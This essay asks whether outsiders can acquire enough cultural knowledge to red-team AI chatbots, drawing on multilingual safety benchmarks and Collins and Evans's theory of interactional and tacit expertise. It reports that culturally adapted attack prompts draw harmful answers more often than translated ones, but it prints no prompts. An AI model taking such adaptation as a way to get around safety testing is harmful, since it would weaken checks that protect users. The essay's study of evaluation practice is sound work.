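# Can outsiders learn a culture well enough to test AI systems for harm in it?

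## The claim that only natives can do the work

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developers can find and correct the fault. Developers, public agencies and university researchers do this in many languages, and they often recruit people raised in the culture concerned. Sociologists of expertise have long studied the related question of whether a person can come to understand a way of life by talking at length with the people who live it. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, of Cardiff University, think that in principle a person can. If they are right, someone raised in Norway could learn to test a chatbot for offence in Indonesia, and the remaining questions are practical ones about how long the learning takes and whether it is worth the effort.

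In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot, in her own language, for a toast to her retiring father-in-law. The chatbot writes that he "has earned his seat by the stove". A tester reads the English translation, takes the line as a kind wish for rest, and marks the answer as safe. Anyone from the woman's district would wince, because families there say this of an old man nobody trusts with money any more. The translation is accurate and the grammar is sound, so even a tester who had studied the language for years at a foreign university might well have passed the answer.

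### Why testers work in many languages

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces red teaming from military war-gaming, where a team had to think like the enemy and attack its own side's plans, to computer security. To red-team a language model, testers write prompts that they expect to draw out dangerous, abusive or false answers, then judge the answers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that draw out a harmful answer. Developers use the successful prompts to retrain the model or build better filters around it.

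Most of this work is in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers from the conferences of the main professional society for language technology, and found that even Mandarin, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. Governments have begun to fill the gap. In late 2024 Singapore ran a challenge with 54 participants from nine countries, according to *Red Teaming for Trust*. They looked for cultural stereotypes in the answers of four models. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, the official account by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, records that they worked in both English and their regional languages.

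An easy way to test in a new language is to translate the English prompts. *IndoSafety* (2025), which describes an Indonesian test set, reports trying this with machine translation and then checking a sample of 100 prompts. Prompts from one of the two English sources read badly in Indonesian. Those from the other read well enough but had little to do with Indonesia, and a native speaker had to edit the material by hand, for instance by considering where to replace "Africans" with "Papuans". *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends rewriting prompts in each language with the culture in mind, and notes that an English name left in a translated prompt mixes two languages and weakens the test.

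*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* measured how much this rewriting matters. It paired each directly translated prompt with a culturally adapted version, in Japanese, Thai, Korean and Khmer, and tried both on four small open models. The adapted prompts succeeded more often in all sixteen combinations of language and model, by 9.3 percentage points on average. A developer who tested only with translated prompts would have overestimated the models' safety.

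Better translation would not remove the problem, because someone can speak a language without knowing the culture. Cultural knowledge is knowing what words, acts and references mean to the members of a culture, including what they find offensive, dangerous or funny. For *Anecdoctoring* (2025), Cuevas, Dash and colleagues collected 9,815 fact-checking articles about false claims, in English and Spanish from the United States and in English and Hindi from India, and used an algorithm to group similar claims. In 95 per cent of the groups, most claims came from a single language and a single country, although English was common to both countries. An American can read an Indian rumour in English without knowing whom it is meant to hurt. The same AI output may also carry little risk in one setting and a good deal in another, depending among other things on local institutions and social norms, according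 to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

### Natives, outsiders and kinds of expertise

A native is someone raised in the culture for which testers are checking a system, and an outsider is someone raised elsewhere, however well they speak the language. Someone who moved to Jakarta at thirty and has lived there for twenty years is therefore an outsider, though they may know a great deal about the culture. Cultural boundaries don't neatly match languages, since speakers of the same language differ in dialect, manners and local ways of telling a story, according to *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026). A native of Jakarta may be close to an outsider in a Papuan village.

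*Rethinking Expertise* by Collins and Evans, as reviewed in *American Scientist* (2008), defines contributory expertise as having enough skill and unspoken knowledge to take full part in an activity. Physicists have it in physics, and natives have it in their own way of life, by living it.

Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about a practice as its practitioners do, and a person can gain it without practising. The standard example is Collins, who spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves and reached the point where he could argue with them about noise in their instruments, though he never worked as a physicist. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) extend the idea from professions to social groups in general, which makes it relevant to culture. They suggest, for example, that men and women understand a good deal of each other's lives through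 talk. Some researchers, whose work is summarised in the University of Waterloo's *Interactional Expertise*, consider the definition too narrow because it may exclude people who know a subject well but do not sound like recognised experts.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea with the sentence "we can know more than we can tell", quoted in the essay *Tacit knowledge* (2020). Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, stresses that some of it goes unspoken only because nobody realised that the other person needed to know it. The remark about the stove is an example, since any native could explain it in a sentence but the tester has no reason to ask.

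### Who says that natives are needed

No researcher, company or public body appears to have said that native testers are irreplaceable. The strongest wording comes from companies that sell something the claim makes more valuable, so it is poor evidence that the claim is true. Careerflow's *Why AI Safety Requires Multilingual Human Experts* states that safety testing in each language "should be conducted by native speakers" who know the relevant field, so that clinicians from the language community would judge medical answers. ActiveFence's *AI Without Borders* advertises safety products built by "native experts who live and breathe local discourse". Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, presents a benchmark written by native speakers on the premise that "true multilingual evaluation requires the deep cultural and linguistic understanding" of people working in their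 own language.

The strongest statement from someone without a commercial stake comes from Hadiya Usman, who works for an organisation that promotes childhood immunisation in northern Nigeria. She argues in *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety* that the faults that matter to people in Nigerian cities such as Lagos and Kano "will not be discovered by English-speaking evaluators working with English-language prompts". Her claim is about people who test in English. She asks safety organisations to recruit speakers of Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, and her wording does not exclude a fluent speaker who grew up somewhere else.

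Researchers mostly make an even weaker claim. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* concludes that results "tend to improve" when studies include native speakers or raters from varied cultures. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, calls the human element crucial, but it contrasts people with automated tools. It asks for people of diverse cultural backgrounds without saying that each must test only the culture they grew up in. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closest to saying that there is no substitute. It advises against replacing human judgement from the world's different cultural regions with language models, but it does not discuss outsiders who have studied a culture.

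Hiring practice varies in the same way. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multicultural safety benchmark, used native speakers, including nine for Malay and six for Tamil in Singapore, and had annotators judge safety within the culture assigned to them. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) went further for one of its tasks and told annotators to answer from "lived cultural experience", without search engines or AI. Other teams admit outsiders. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) used its own authors as annotators for a safety test in several African languages, all of them "native speakers or culturally familiar" with the languages.

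*CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of cultural competence, is the clearest case of a project that used non-native annotators. It accepted native speakers and near-natives with more than five consecutive years of residence and study in the language community. Four of its fifteen annotators were Chinese nationals who worked on Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese. The profile of the annotator for Japanese lists ten years of study and one of residence, so the builders seem to have applied the rule loosely. They evidently did not believe that only a native could do the job, but hiring non-natives does not prove that they did it well.

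### Four claims in one

The statement that the work needs natives can mean any of four things:

1. No outsider can acquire the cultural knowledge that the testing requires.
2. Natives have more of this knowledge on average.
3. Hiring natives costs less than training outsiders.
4. Natives have a right to decide what counts as harm to them.

A person can believe that natives know more, cost less and have the right to decide, and still reject the claim that outsiders can't learn the culture. Much of the disagreement about native testers comes from treating support for one of these claims as support for another. A theory of expertise explains what people can learn and how, so it bears directly only on whether outsiders can learn the culture and how far they usually lag behind natives.

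One well-documented exception would refute the claim that no outsider can learn a culture well enough. The exception would be a person raised elsewhere who, in fresh material, catches remarks like the one about the stove as reliably as natives do. An outsider's failure is weaker evidence, because the person may not have had every opportunity to learn. Collins and Evans make this point about their own theory, and add that a success supports it only if the person's understanding came from talk alone. That second condition doesn't apply here, since an outsider who learned by marrying into the culture and working in it for twenty years would also refute the claim. This makes the claim easier to refute than their theory is to confirm.

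The best test of the claim about averages would have natives and outsiders judge the same answers, and record how long each outsider had lived in the culture or studied it. It would also compare each native's verdicts with those of the other natives, since natives can miss things too. The usual evidence is less direct. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values* estimates that current datasets could miss about 10 per cent of unsafe items if raters from some cultural regions are absent. That is a good reason to recruit widely, but the estimate does not measure how many of those items a well-prepared outsider would catch. Similarly, the 9.3-point gain from adapted prompts does not show who can write the better prompts. More cultural knowledge does not always make a better tester either. Cuevas and colleagues note that professional translators can struggle to imitate real disinformation,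 which also takes psychological skill and a feel for social media.

Cost depends on wages, training time and error rates. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages, hired 50 students from a top university in the region at 18 US dollars an hour, which it describes as higher than usual, and admitted only those who passed a trial on ten samples. At that rate, a thousand hours of work costs 18,000 dollars. Five years of residence and study for one outsider would cost far more, so for a single culture natives are almost certainly cheaper than an outsider who starts from nothing. The comparison changes if the outsider has already learned the culture for other reasons, as the near-natives of *CulturALL* had. Natives also need training. Usman, translating a leaflet about AI safety, found no Hausa word for "prompt" in its technical sense, and anyone teaching red-teaming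 in Hausa would first have to create some of the vocabulary.

Whether natives have a right to decide depends on who bears the harm, who may speak for a group, and what to do when its members disagree, so no test of skill could settle it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) relies on the claim that they have this right when it calls for "community-owned evaluation sets that no single vendor controls", since ownership is a matter of control, and a group may want control regardless of who is best at finding faults. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) sought to separate expertise from political rights. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) does so by distinguishing the technical and political sides of any public decision about technology. People earn a place on the technical side through relevant expertise or experience, and have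 one on the political side because they hold a stake. A stakeholder can vote, answer a survey or send a proxy, but an expert can be replaced only by someone equally expert.

The distinction allows for arrangements in red-teaming that the slogan about natives leaves out. A community could decide by survey which remarks count as insults, then bring in a skilled outsider to hunt for them. Her skill would not entitle her to a vote on the list. Collins and colleagues also warn against presenting one kind of reason as the other. Their example is the Brent Spar, an oil installation that campaigners kept from being disposed of at sea, although all parties to the technical debate came to agree that sea disposal was ecologically sounder. They regard the wish to keep the sea pure as a legitimate political aim that nobody should present as a technical finding. A developer who hires natives because they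 are entitled to a say should give that as the reason, since the claim that outsiders cannot learn is factual and may turn out to be false.

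## Understanding a practice through its language

Collins and Evans argue that people can understand a way of life they have not lived. Their argument began in a dispute about computers, years before either of them applied it to whole cultures.

The philosopher Peter Winch, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, argued that the way people live together and the concepts they think with depend on each other, and Collins starts from this idea. Tennis players have a use for the word "tie-break", and the word means what it does because people play. A group's language and its practices together make what Wittgenstein called a form of life. Collins and Evans add that an individual need not acquire both, which they call the separation principle. Someone who spends years talking with players can become fluent in the language of tennis without playing, and can understand the game through that fluency. The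 principle holds only for individuals, since a group in which nobody played would not develop the language of tennis.

In this argument, people show their understanding of a practice in conversation. Someone who doesn't play tennis but is fluent in its language can answer questions about the game, follow a dispute about tactics and say what a player should have done, but talking alone won't teach them to hit a forehand.

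The conclusion follows only if fluency brings understanding with it. If a language were just vocabulary and grammar, a person could produce correct sentences about tennis and understand very little of it. Collins and Evans hold that speaking is itself a practice, full of tacit knowledge that people pick up from other speakers. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) writes that language "contains" practice because the people who do the work shape the words, which then carry what they have learned by doing it. A newcomer absorbs much of this from how speakers use the words and what they leave unsaid. He claims that the newcomer can then make practical judgements as sound as a practitioner's. Most of the philosophical criticism is aimed at the premise that fluency brings understanding.

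Collins defends the idea that people can understand a practice through its language, without doing it, by pointing to how specialists work together. In a large physics project, someone who builds mirrors cannot do the work of someone who analyses data, yet they coordinate in detail. Each practises one speciality, or perhaps two, and understands the others through a shared technical language. On this account, every physicist already understands most of the field without doing it, and a fluent sociologist who practises nothing differs from any one of them by a single skill. This understates the difference, because physicists also share years of mathematics and laboratory training. But it is hard to dispute that specialists understand work they do not do, and the same is true of managers. Directors of big scientific projects make technical decisions about sciences in which they have never done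 research, and the researchers have to accept those decisions.

### The lion and Madeleine

Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had long argued that computers would need bodies to be intelligent, thought this was because a lion's knees do not bend as ours do, so it would have no concept of a chair. In *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Collins (1996) argued instead that we would not understand the lion because most of its friends had lion-like bodies and interests. A lion cub that could speak and was brought up among people would learn to talk about chairs as they do "in spite of its funny legs". The bodies of a group's members shape its concepts, but a single member with a different body can still learn them.

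Collins had one real case to consider alongside the lion thought experiment. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described a woman he called Madeleine, blind and severely disabled from birth, who could not carry out simple tasks yet spoke fluently after a lifetime of conversation with her carers. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, cited her case against Dreyfus, arguing that if she could master language without a working body, a computer might too. Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but thought computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialise them.

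Madeleine is weak evidence. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks's account is "not a reliable source" because he had a different purpose. He was portraying a patient, and we can't tell from a portrait whether she understood cooking, for example, as well as someone who cooks. They also think the theory needs some modifying, because certain conditions present from birth affect early brain development. By 2020 Collins had concluded that he must revise his earlier positions on both Madeleine and the lion. These doubts matter less for cultural testing than for the debate about machines, since an adult outsider already has a first language and a lifetime of ordinary bodily experience.

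### From a book review to a hypothesis

The 1996 review contains the idea of interactional expertise but not the term. Collins coined the term during fieldwork in the late 1990s to describe his own ability to join in the physicists' technical talk. It first appeared in print in the 2002 paper on the third wave of science studies, where Collins and Evans defined it loosely as enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with the people under study and analyse them sociologically. They wanted to persuade fellow sociologists to treat expertise as something real, so they appealed to a kind that sociologists themselves had. Collins later said he might have called it something like "linguistic culture".

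In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) connected the fieldwork to the argument about lions. He placed the ability to talk expertly about a practice between facts a person can state and bodily skills. He accepted that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but denied that each speaker needs such a body to learn it.

*Rethinking Expertise* (2007) replaced the loose definition of interactional expertise with a stricter one, mastery of a speciality's language without mastery of its practice, and added the strong interactional hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, someone with interactional expertise alone can, in principle, become as fluent in the language of a field as a full practitioner, so that no test using only language could tell them apart. Collins and Evans offered it as a bold conjecture in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense,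 a risky claim that others can try to refute.

This hypothesis is hard to test, since a failure counts against it only if the person had every chance to learn, and a pass counts for it only if the person learned from talk alone. The best solution is to study people who have clearly been immersed in talk about a practice but have never taken part in it. People blind from a very early age are one such group. They have spent their lives among sighted speakers, so a poor result from them would have been hard to explain away. Collins and Evans tested them in 2007, "not really believing" their own hypothesis and hoping to find where it broke down, and were surprised when it did not.

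### Which kind of expertise an outsider has

Practitioners can also talk about their practice, so by 2011 Collins was using the term "special interactional experts" for people who can only talk about it. Examples include sociologists of science, specialist journalists, and coaches who never played the sport. They stand out for making a particular effort to learn a language that is not theirs.

In 2015 Collins and Evans added the idea of ubiquitous interactional expertise, the understanding ordinary people have of groups they meet all the time, as men and women have of each other. This understanding is partial, and some people have very little of it. Collins and Evans do not claim a sharp boundary between the two kinds and treat the choice of label as a matter of convenience.

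Someone in Oslo who deliberately learns Indonesian culture through long conversations with Indonesians would have special interactional expertise. A Norwegian who grew up next door to an Indonesian family and picked up their ways without trying would have some of the ubiquitous kind. A woman who moved to Jakarta at thirty and stayed for twenty years fits neither label well. She has worked there, quarrelled with landlords and buried friends, and has become a practitioner of much of the culture, though she remains an outsider by upbringing. Being an outsider is therefore different from being an interactional expert, and doubts about how much people can learn through talk do not automatically apply to outsiders who have also taken part in the culture.

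### What fluency looked like in one argument

The term describes something more demanding than keeping up with the conversation at a dinner party. Collins and Evans show this with the transcript of a quarrel that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. LIGO looked for these minute ripples in space by bouncing laser light along arms four kilometres long. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, believed that the team needed more basic research on its 40-metre prototype before it could build the full-sized machines with confidence. He worried about noise, meaning any disturbance that might drown out the signal. Collins put Spero's case to Barish.

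Barish's answer looked decisive. The prototype could already sense a displacement of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. Lengthening the arms from 40 metres to 4,000 would gain a factor of a hundred, giving the 10⁻²¹ the project required. Any unexplained noise amounted to perhaps a factor of two, so the remaining work was engineering. Collins stops the transcript here and challenges the reader to work out what he should say next. Anyone who can, he writes, may know as much as he does, in which case his long stay among the physicists was perhaps unnecessary.

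Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled" at the time, meaning set up to send its laser light back through the instrument to strengthen the beam. Barish said no. Collins asked why the big machine would need power-recycling if it differed from the prototype only in length. Barish explained that longer arms need more light to keep down the noise that comes from light arriving in separate particles. The big machine would therefore have to run in an arrangement that had not been fully explored on the prototype. Collins asked whether some noise could depend on the arrangement. "Of course," said Barish, though he classed it as technical noise, which is tedious to remove but not a fundamental obstacle. Collins replied that the previous director, Robbie Vogt, had claimed that unexpected noise appeared every time the arrangement changed. Barish classed that as technical too.

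Besides knowing what power-recycling is, Collins had to see, in the middle of a heated conversation, that the argument from length worked only if the two machines ran in the same way. The transcript is limited as evidence, because Collins chose the passage, wrote the commentary and had Spero's objections to build on. He did not change Barish's mind or claim a right to. In *Gravity's Shadow*, his 2004 book about the field, he writes that nothing depends on his own opinion, while Barish has to act on his and take responsibility for it. Collins later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and afterwards called the attempt futile.

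A cultural tester might ask a question like Collins's when a native reviewer defends the toast about the seat by the stove on the grounds that the phrase comes from a song everyone in the district loves. A tester who had only looked up the phrase would accept this defense, but one with Collins's kind of fluency would ask whether the old man in the song still controls the money.

### Objections about the body

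Dreyfus held that nobody can understand a practice without being highly skilled in it. Collins answered by pointing to the division of labour: if Dreyfus were right, specialists who cannot do one another's jobs could not work together, and plainly they do. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argued that Collins misunderstands what it is to have a body. In a later exchange, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), the philosopher Evan Selinger allowed that Collins's evidence was valuable, but argued that people need bodies to acquire language in the first place. He challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Selinger and Dreyfus held that Madeleine had a body with a front and a back, and so proved nothing about entities without one. Collins replied that the interesting fact was how fluent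 she had become with so little, and he has since described the requirement as a body adequate for taking part in spoken conversation.

Selinger's challenge is serious for anyone who wants to build a fluent machine, but it hardly applies to a Norwegian learning about Indonesia, who has a human body and learned a first language with it. A narrower worry does apply to her. In a 2007 paper summarised by Cardiff University's *Publications*, Theresa Schilhab asks how someone can understand hammering without ever having felt a hammer hit their thumb. She suggests that part of the answer is mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person acts and when they watch someone else act. *Derived embodiment and imaginative capacities in interactional expertise* (2013) likewise argues that competent speech draws on a "derived" kind of bodily experience. If so, an outsider understands talk about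 fasting partly through her own hunger. She may then understand the hunger but miss what it is like when the whole street is hungry and waiting for sunset together.

Rodrigo Ribeiro bases his objection on fieldwork with three interpreters who had helped a Japanese steel company pass its technology to a Brazilian one for more than thirty years. To translate properly they had to become interactional experts in steelmaking, but they also worked close to the steelmaking itself, and Ribeiro concluded that this "physical contiguity" undoubtedly made the learning easier. He later reported that people more deeply immersed in practical matters understand them better. Collins and Evans reply that anyone would expect this, since people who spend more time around a practice also hear more of its talk, so the finding is only weak evidence about what talk alone can do. That is fair, but if exposure to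 a practice and exposure to its talk usually come together, then few of the people who seem to have learned from talk alone really did. Whichever side is right, Ribeiro's observation is a reason for testers to learn a culture by going there rather than from a distance.

### Objections about the definition

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, accept the idea of interactional expertise but object to how its inventors, Collins and Evans, measure it. They argue that Collins and Evans have come to rely on whether a person can pass as a practitioner in an imitation game, a written test in which a judge tries to tell the person from a real practitioner. They doubt that the AIDS activists who changed American drug trials in the 1980s and 1990s would have passed, since the activists openly criticized the medical establishment and many lacked academic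 training. Yet the activists knew enough to persuade researchers that a drug with serious side effects could be better than no drug for patients with a fatal diagnosis. Collins, by contrast, had a doctorate and a university post, like the physicists he imitated, which may have made passing easier for him. Plaisance and Kennedy would return to the 2002 wording and count anyone who can speak the language and interact fruitfully with practitioners. They think such people are valuable for their different viewpoint, which the imitation game does not take into account.

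Collins and Evans answer that they never made passing the test a condition of having the expertise. Most of their experiments compare groups and reveal nothing about individuals, and they concede that the test may set an impossibly high standard for ordinary fieldworkers. But they reject the looser definition. They give the example of parents who believed that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella had caused their children's autism. These parents had vivid experience, strong views and a great deal at stake, but they did not know the science, and a definition that counted interesting contributions could easily have included them. Collins and Evans would ask how long and how deeply a person has been immersed in the experts' talk.

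Each side has a point that applies to red-teaming. Testers don't need to pass as natives, and requiring this would exclude people who could spot the insult in the toast but whose accent or jokes would give them away. However, someone who has visited a country twice and feels strongly about it may interact with its people in very interesting ways and still miss the insult. Developers therefore need a way to check a tester's understanding that doesn't rely on the tester's own confidence.

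Goddiksen (2014) complains that neither interactional nor contributory expertise has a clear definition, and separates the ability to converse with practitioners from the ability to imitate them. The paper also sees no reason in principle why someone could not gain a basic form of interactional expertise by reading the primary literature. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, welcome the questions about definition but reject the idea that reading could be enough. They consider immersion part of what "interactional expertise" means, because some tacit knowledge belongs to a group and a person can acquire it only in the group's company.

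Two cases suggest that reading alone is not enough to understand a practice. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves had long been rejected, published a paper linking those claims to bursts of gamma rays. Specialists ignored it, but someone who knew the field only from its journals could not have known that, because the paper looked like any other. The second case did far more damage. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, read scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals from using it to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Martin Weinel, whose study Cardiff University summarises, attributes the error to Mbeki's reading the papers without contact with scientists who could have told him which ones to discount. A tester who learned about a country only from its novels and newspapers would run the same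 kind of risk, since she might not know which newspaper people there buy for its football coverage but don't believe.

Goddiksen does have a case that the distinction is vague. Collins and colleagues concede that they still cannot draw the line between interactional and contributory expertise for literary critics, who practise by talking, or for peer reviewers, who contribute to a science by commenting on it. They call the problem philosophically irritating but think that nothing practical depends on it.

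### From specialities to whole cultures

In 2002 Collins and Evans restricted their category of "experience-based" experts to people with specialist abilities, reasoning that everyone has enormous expertise in speaking a language and getting along in a society, so a term that covered all of it would not distinguish experts from anyone else. By 2015 they were applying interactional expertise to any identifiable social group, and in 2020 Collins claimed that, in the right circumstances, a competent person from any human group can understand the culture of any other without taking part in its practices. But most of the worked evidence had come from specialities, and a culture differs from a speciality in ways that affect the argument.

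People don't practise a culture as a physicist practises physics, so the nearest thing to contributory expertise in a culture would be the ability to live as a competent member of it, which includes bringing up children there, hosting a wedding, or falling out with a neighbour and making up. Performing its customs without understanding them would not count. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte describe how technicians in climate laboratories wash sediment cores without knowing the theory, whereas interpreting the results requires command of the field's language. A foreign wedding guest can likewise hand over an envelope of money on cue, but deciding how much to put in when the families have not spoken for a year takes a member's understanding.

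No native has all of this. The fisherman has never worked in a bank, the unbeliever has not prayed since school, and no man in the village has given birth. They understand one another largely through talk, so part of any native's knowledge of the culture is interactional, and to that extent the argument from the division of labour applies to cultures too. It is weaker here, though, because the fluent sociologist lacked one speciality and a physics training, while the outsider lacks everything that natives of all trades share, such as the same school songs and the same scoldings. Talk would have to make up for much more missing practice than in the physics case, and it is unclear whether it can.

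Much of social life, however, consists of talk. People apologise, flatter, tease and insult one another in words, and someone who teases her Indonesian friends well is already doing something Indonesians do. The difficulty of separating talk from practice, which Collins and colleagues set aside as a borderline puzzle about literary critics, is therefore central to any account of culture. This complicates the theory but makes the outsider's task easier. A text chatbot produces only words, so much of what a tester must judge belongs to the part of a culture that conversation teaches best.

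The strong hypothesis is harder to defend. Collins and Evans suggest that anyone who claims interactional expertise should imagine an ideal test, with the questions confined to the technical substance of the field and all signs of a different upbringing removed. This is reasonable for physics, because where a physicist went to school has no bearing on noise in an interferometer. But upbringing is much of the substance of a culture. Some of the best questions are about it, such as what your grandmother did when you came home late. Excluding them weakens the test, but an outsider who answers them honestly will be caught. If the hypothesis means that an outsider could pass as a native in any conversation, it is probably false unless she invents a childhood. She may still be able to learn to tell an insult from a kindness as reliably as natives do. That weaker claim is what matters for testing,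 and the philosophical argument leaves it open.

Collins also distinguishes understanding a language from translating it. Two languages may contain concepts that do not match, so a person fluent in both may find no exact way to put a remark from one into the other. A tester might understand the line about the stove perfectly but have no English equivalent to give the developer, and would have to explain it instead.

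Ribeiro's interpreters are the closest example in this literature of outsiders working between two cultures, since each was an outsider to one side unless brought up in both. In a second paper from 2007, Ribeiro describes them as buffers who kept relations cordial by preventing direct confrontation between Japanese and Brazilian colleagues whose beliefs and customs clashed. To do that, they presumably had to notice what would offend before anyone took offence. This is close to what a red-teamer does, except that a red-teamer wants to record the offence rather than prevent it. Nobody scored the interpreters' judgements against those of natives, and they had been doing the job for three decades.

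## Which cultural knowledge can be told, which must be absorbed, and how long it takes

Hardly any tester will have thirty years to learn a culture, as Ribeiro's interpreters did. How much time she needs depends on what she has to learn. A native could explain some of it in a sentence, as with the seat by the stove, but could not explain other parts in a whole afternoon. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts unspoken knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to why it goes unspoken. He later admitted that all his earlier writing on the subject had mixed these kinds together.

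### Why some knowledge goes unspoken

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could put into words but has not. Collins thinks it goes unsaid for ordinary reasons, because people keep secrets, don't think to explain, or find explaining more trouble than it is worth. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a new type that American laboratories already had working. The published papers gave details down to machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers. But only scientists who had spent time with the builders of a working laser managed to make one, according to Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, an essay that quotes Collins's book at length.

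The papers could leave out very small details. Some people built successful lasers without knowing that the lead at the top needed to be short, because they had copied a design in which it already was. Collins (2001) uses "mismatched salience" for one common version of the problem, in which the person who knows does not realise that the visitor needs telling, and the visitor does not know what to ask. They solve it by watching each other work. Visitors also pick up habits without either side noticing that anything important has been passed on. In a later case, only one group, in Russia, could measure a certain property of small sapphire crystals. A group in Glasgow managed it after working with a Russian visitor for about a week.

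Critics have asked whether this is tacit knowledge. Taber (2013) points out in *Personal or Collective Knowledge* that if one person knows a fact and doesn't mention it, the fact is explicit to her, and the other person is just ignorant of it. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions both the definition of the category and its name. The complaint is reasonable but makes little difference to a learner. As Collins notes, the three kinds feel alike to the person experiencing them, and in each case she has to spend time with people who know.

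Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge that people hold in their bodies, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Polanyi worked out a rule for balancing. When the bicycle leans by an angle α at speed v, the rider should steer towards the lean in a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Nobody can ride by applying the rule, because the human brain and body react too slowly, though a quick robot might. Engineers can write the knowledge down, and perhaps build it into a machine, but a person still has to practise. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique, objects that Collins confuses the knowledge with the task. A skilled typist's own knowledge of the keyboard stays the same whether or not someone has built a machine that types. This objection is sound for learners, because a robot that can ride by the formula does not help a person balance.

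Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it only by living or talking among the group's members. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, but riding through traffic is largely collective. A cyclist at a busy junction has to catch a driver's eye in a way that gets her across safely without provoking him, and how to do this differs between Amsterdam, Rome and Delhi. Another of Collins's examples is how close to walk to a stranger without seeming rude or threatening. No society has a codified rule for this, and the limits shift over time. The physician Stephen Henry explains in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* that such judgements depend on their context, so no explicit rule can cover every case.

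Collins says that collective knowledge resists explanation "as far as we can foresee". He means that small advances on what we know now will not explain it, though he allows that some genius may do so tomorrow. Taber doubts even this qualified claim. He argues that if people can detect the cues that tell them how to behave, somebody could in principle list the cues and program them into a machine. Until somebody produces that list, a learner has to get this knowledge by spending time with people who have it.

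Collins also thinks that the knowledge resides in the group, and that each individual is a "temporary and leaky repository" and a kind of parasite. Taber replies that a parasite lives off something separate from itself, whereas a society consists of its members and has no other source of knowledge. He compares individuals to the cells of a body instead. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence concerns only social interaction and does not establish any collective fact. An outsider doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on every view she has to mix with the members to learn.

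### Five examples

Collins warns against classifying a whole skill as one kind of knowledge. When a reviewer gave a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge, Collins answered that the kinds usually occur together and that the craftsman has all of them. Most items of culture also combine several kinds, but a tester can still ask which part of an item she is likely to get wrong.

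Indonesians type "wkwkwk" where English speakers type "hahaha". This is the easiest sort of relational knowledge, which an outsider can get from a few comment threads or a list of slang. Judging whether a bank's chatbot may use "wkwkwk" with a customer who has just lost her savings takes collective knowledge, though in this case an outsider could probably judge correctly from their own manners.

A political taboo is also relational, but people have a reason for not explaining it. Suppose that everyone in a small town knows which families broke a strike forty years ago, and nobody mentions it at weddings. Lynch, in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that for Collins a secret is tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships. An outsider could find the names in the local newspaper's archive, but it would not show her that the subject is still unmentionable. She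 must ask someone who trusts her, in private, because asking at a wedding would break the taboo.

Many Indonesians point with the thumb because they find a pointing index finger rude. An outsider can be told this in one sentence, but making the gesture naturally takes somatic knowledge, which comes from copying people and practising. Commoncog retells how the tennis coach Timothy Gallwey skipped his usual explanations, hit ten forehands in front of a beginner and let him imitate them, with good results. A tester of a text chatbot hardly needs this kind of knowledge, because she can recognise that the chatbot has given a tourist wrong advice about pointing even if she makes the gesture awkwardly herself. Testing voice systems would require more of it, since tone of voice is partly somatic.

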